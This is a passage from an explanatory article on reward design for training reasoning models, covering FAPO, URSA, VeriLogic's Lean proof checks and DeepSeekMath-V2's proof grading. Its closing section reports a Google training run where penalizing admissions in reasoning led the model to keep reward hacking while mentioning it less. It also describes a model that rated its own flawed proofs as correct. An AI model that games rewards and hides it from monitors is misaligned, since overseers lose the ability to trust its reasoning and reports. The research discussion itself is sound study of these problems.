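| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The flawed shares come from Qwen3-32B's judgments, and FAPO's grader was trained on Qwen3-32B's labels. The FAPO model could therefore have learned to avoid whatever Qwen3-32B marks as flawed, including things that aren't errors. Human reviewers also found fewer flawed solutions from the FAPO model (9 of 60) than from the model trained on answers alone (15 of 60), but they checked only 20 solutions per model on each test. The GPQA results suggest that flawed successes are a bigger problem with multiple-choice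 questions, and that FAPO did little to reduce them there.

URSA's remedy is similar. It halves the reward for a right answer if the PRM's score falls by at least 30% from one step to the next. URSA had found that the PRM could still rank solutions and spot errors during training, even though its absolute scores worked poorly as rewards. Looking for a sudden drop also avoids punishing a solution merely for being long. This method improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by a relative 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for answer rewards alone.

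On a scale where a wrong answer earns 0 and a sound solution earns 1, both methods give a flawed success 1/2 by default. A larger penalty helped FAPO, which did best at 1/3 in a test on the 7B model, but not URSA, which did best at 1/2 and worst at 0. Treating a flawed success as a complete failure relies heavily on the step grader, so the right penalty probably depends on how accurate that grader is.

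### Separate rewards for separate parts

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give different parts of a response different rewards. The model gets some premises and a claim, and must decide whether the claim is true, false or unknown. It writes an argument for each possibility and then an answer. The arguments for "true" and "false" can include a proof in Lean, the formal language used in LeanPRM, and a program checks the proof.

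The whole response receives an advantage based mainly on the answer. Each argument also receives an advantage of its own, based on whether its verdict is right, whether Lean accepts its proof (except for "unknown"), and whether it agrees with the proof result and the final answer. For a token inside an argument,

advantage = advantage from the answer + λ × advantage from that argument.

Suppose the claim is true and the model answers "true", but Lean rejects its proof. The argument earns 1 for its verdict, 0 for its proof and 0 for consistency, because the model claimed a proof it didn't have. Checking only the final answer would have rewarded the whole response.

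The researchers tested where the extra credit should go, using Qwen3-8B and 1,700 questions from six logic benchmarks:

| Where the credit for each argument goes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (answer and format rewards only) | 92.70% |
| To that argument | 93.67% |
| To the whole response | 90.76% |
| To a random stretch of the same length | 86.86% |
| To the opposite argument, for "true" and "false" | 72.75% |

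Misplaced credit clearly did harm, but the benefit of placing it correctly is less certain because a gain of 0.97 points is only about 16 questions. Training with random numbers as rewards raised accuracy from 90.00% to 91.94%, so something other than the content of the reward may have produced much of the gain from ordinary training. The complete system reached 96.53%, but it could also revise rejected proofs up to three times using Lean's error messages. These figures measure only the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show how often the written arguments were sound.

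### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean accepts a proof only if every formal step is valid, so a model can't pass by sounding confident or adding steps. As with LeanPRM's labels, this doesn't guarantee that the translation from English is correct, a limitation Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

One of their problems asks whether a man named Elian has bad taste. The premises imply that he has good taste, and one is that he can't have both good and bad taste, so the correct answer is "false". If the translation changed that premise to "if Elian has good taste, he has bad taste", Lean would accept a proof that he has bad taste. Every formal step would be valid, but the answer to the original question would be wrong.

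A failed proof is also weak evidence that a claim doesn't follow, because the model may have missed a proof that exists. So the model doesn't earn credit for answering "unknown" just by failing to prove the claim either true or false.

Over several rounds of repairs based on Lean's feedback, the share of translations that Lean could process rose from 58.0% to 99.6%, and the share of successful proofs rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. The feedback helped with translation only in a limited sense, because a translation that Lean can process may still state the wrong problem.

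### Grading whole proofs

Another option is to drop the final answer and grade the argument in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to score whole proofs without a reference solution. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. Experts supplied the first labels. The grader's reward was

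1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

This reward has the same weakness as an answer check, because a grader could give a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that didn't exist. The researchers trained a second grader to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the result. The second grader's average rating of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores remained as accurate as before.

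The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Without special training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Its reward became

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment,

provided that the response has the required format. The quality term depends on how close the model's own score is to the grader's and on whether the problems it reports are real. If the written assessment is otherwise faultless, the rewards are:

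| Grader's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw earns a higher reward than hiding it, but fixing the flaw earns a much higher reward still. Training therefore encourages the model to look for errors before it finishes.

As the proofs improved, they became harder to label. Shao and colleagues had the grader analyse each proof many times and the second grader check the reported problems. If the second grader confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely.

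The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. These results took a lot of computation. The search began with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the arguments in the highest-scoring proofs, so these results are stronger evidence of valid reasoning than the accuracy figures for the other methods. But they don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the researchers didn't train a matching model on final answers.

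Grading the whole proof resolves the conflict between step scores and final answers by treating the argument itself as the outcome to be graded, but it doesn't solve credit assignment. The researchers trained with GRPO, so a single fatal error still lowers the credit for every sound step in the proof.

### Penalizing what a model admits

A reward based on written reasoning can also change what a model reveals without improving its behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that penalized reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The run accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning.

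The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. During training, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might therefore have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

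In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It is less clear whether the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, since models often find more hacks as training continues.

DeepSeekMath-V2's reward creates the opposite incentive, because a model with a flawed proof earns more by admitting the flaw. In Google's run, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the admission. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.
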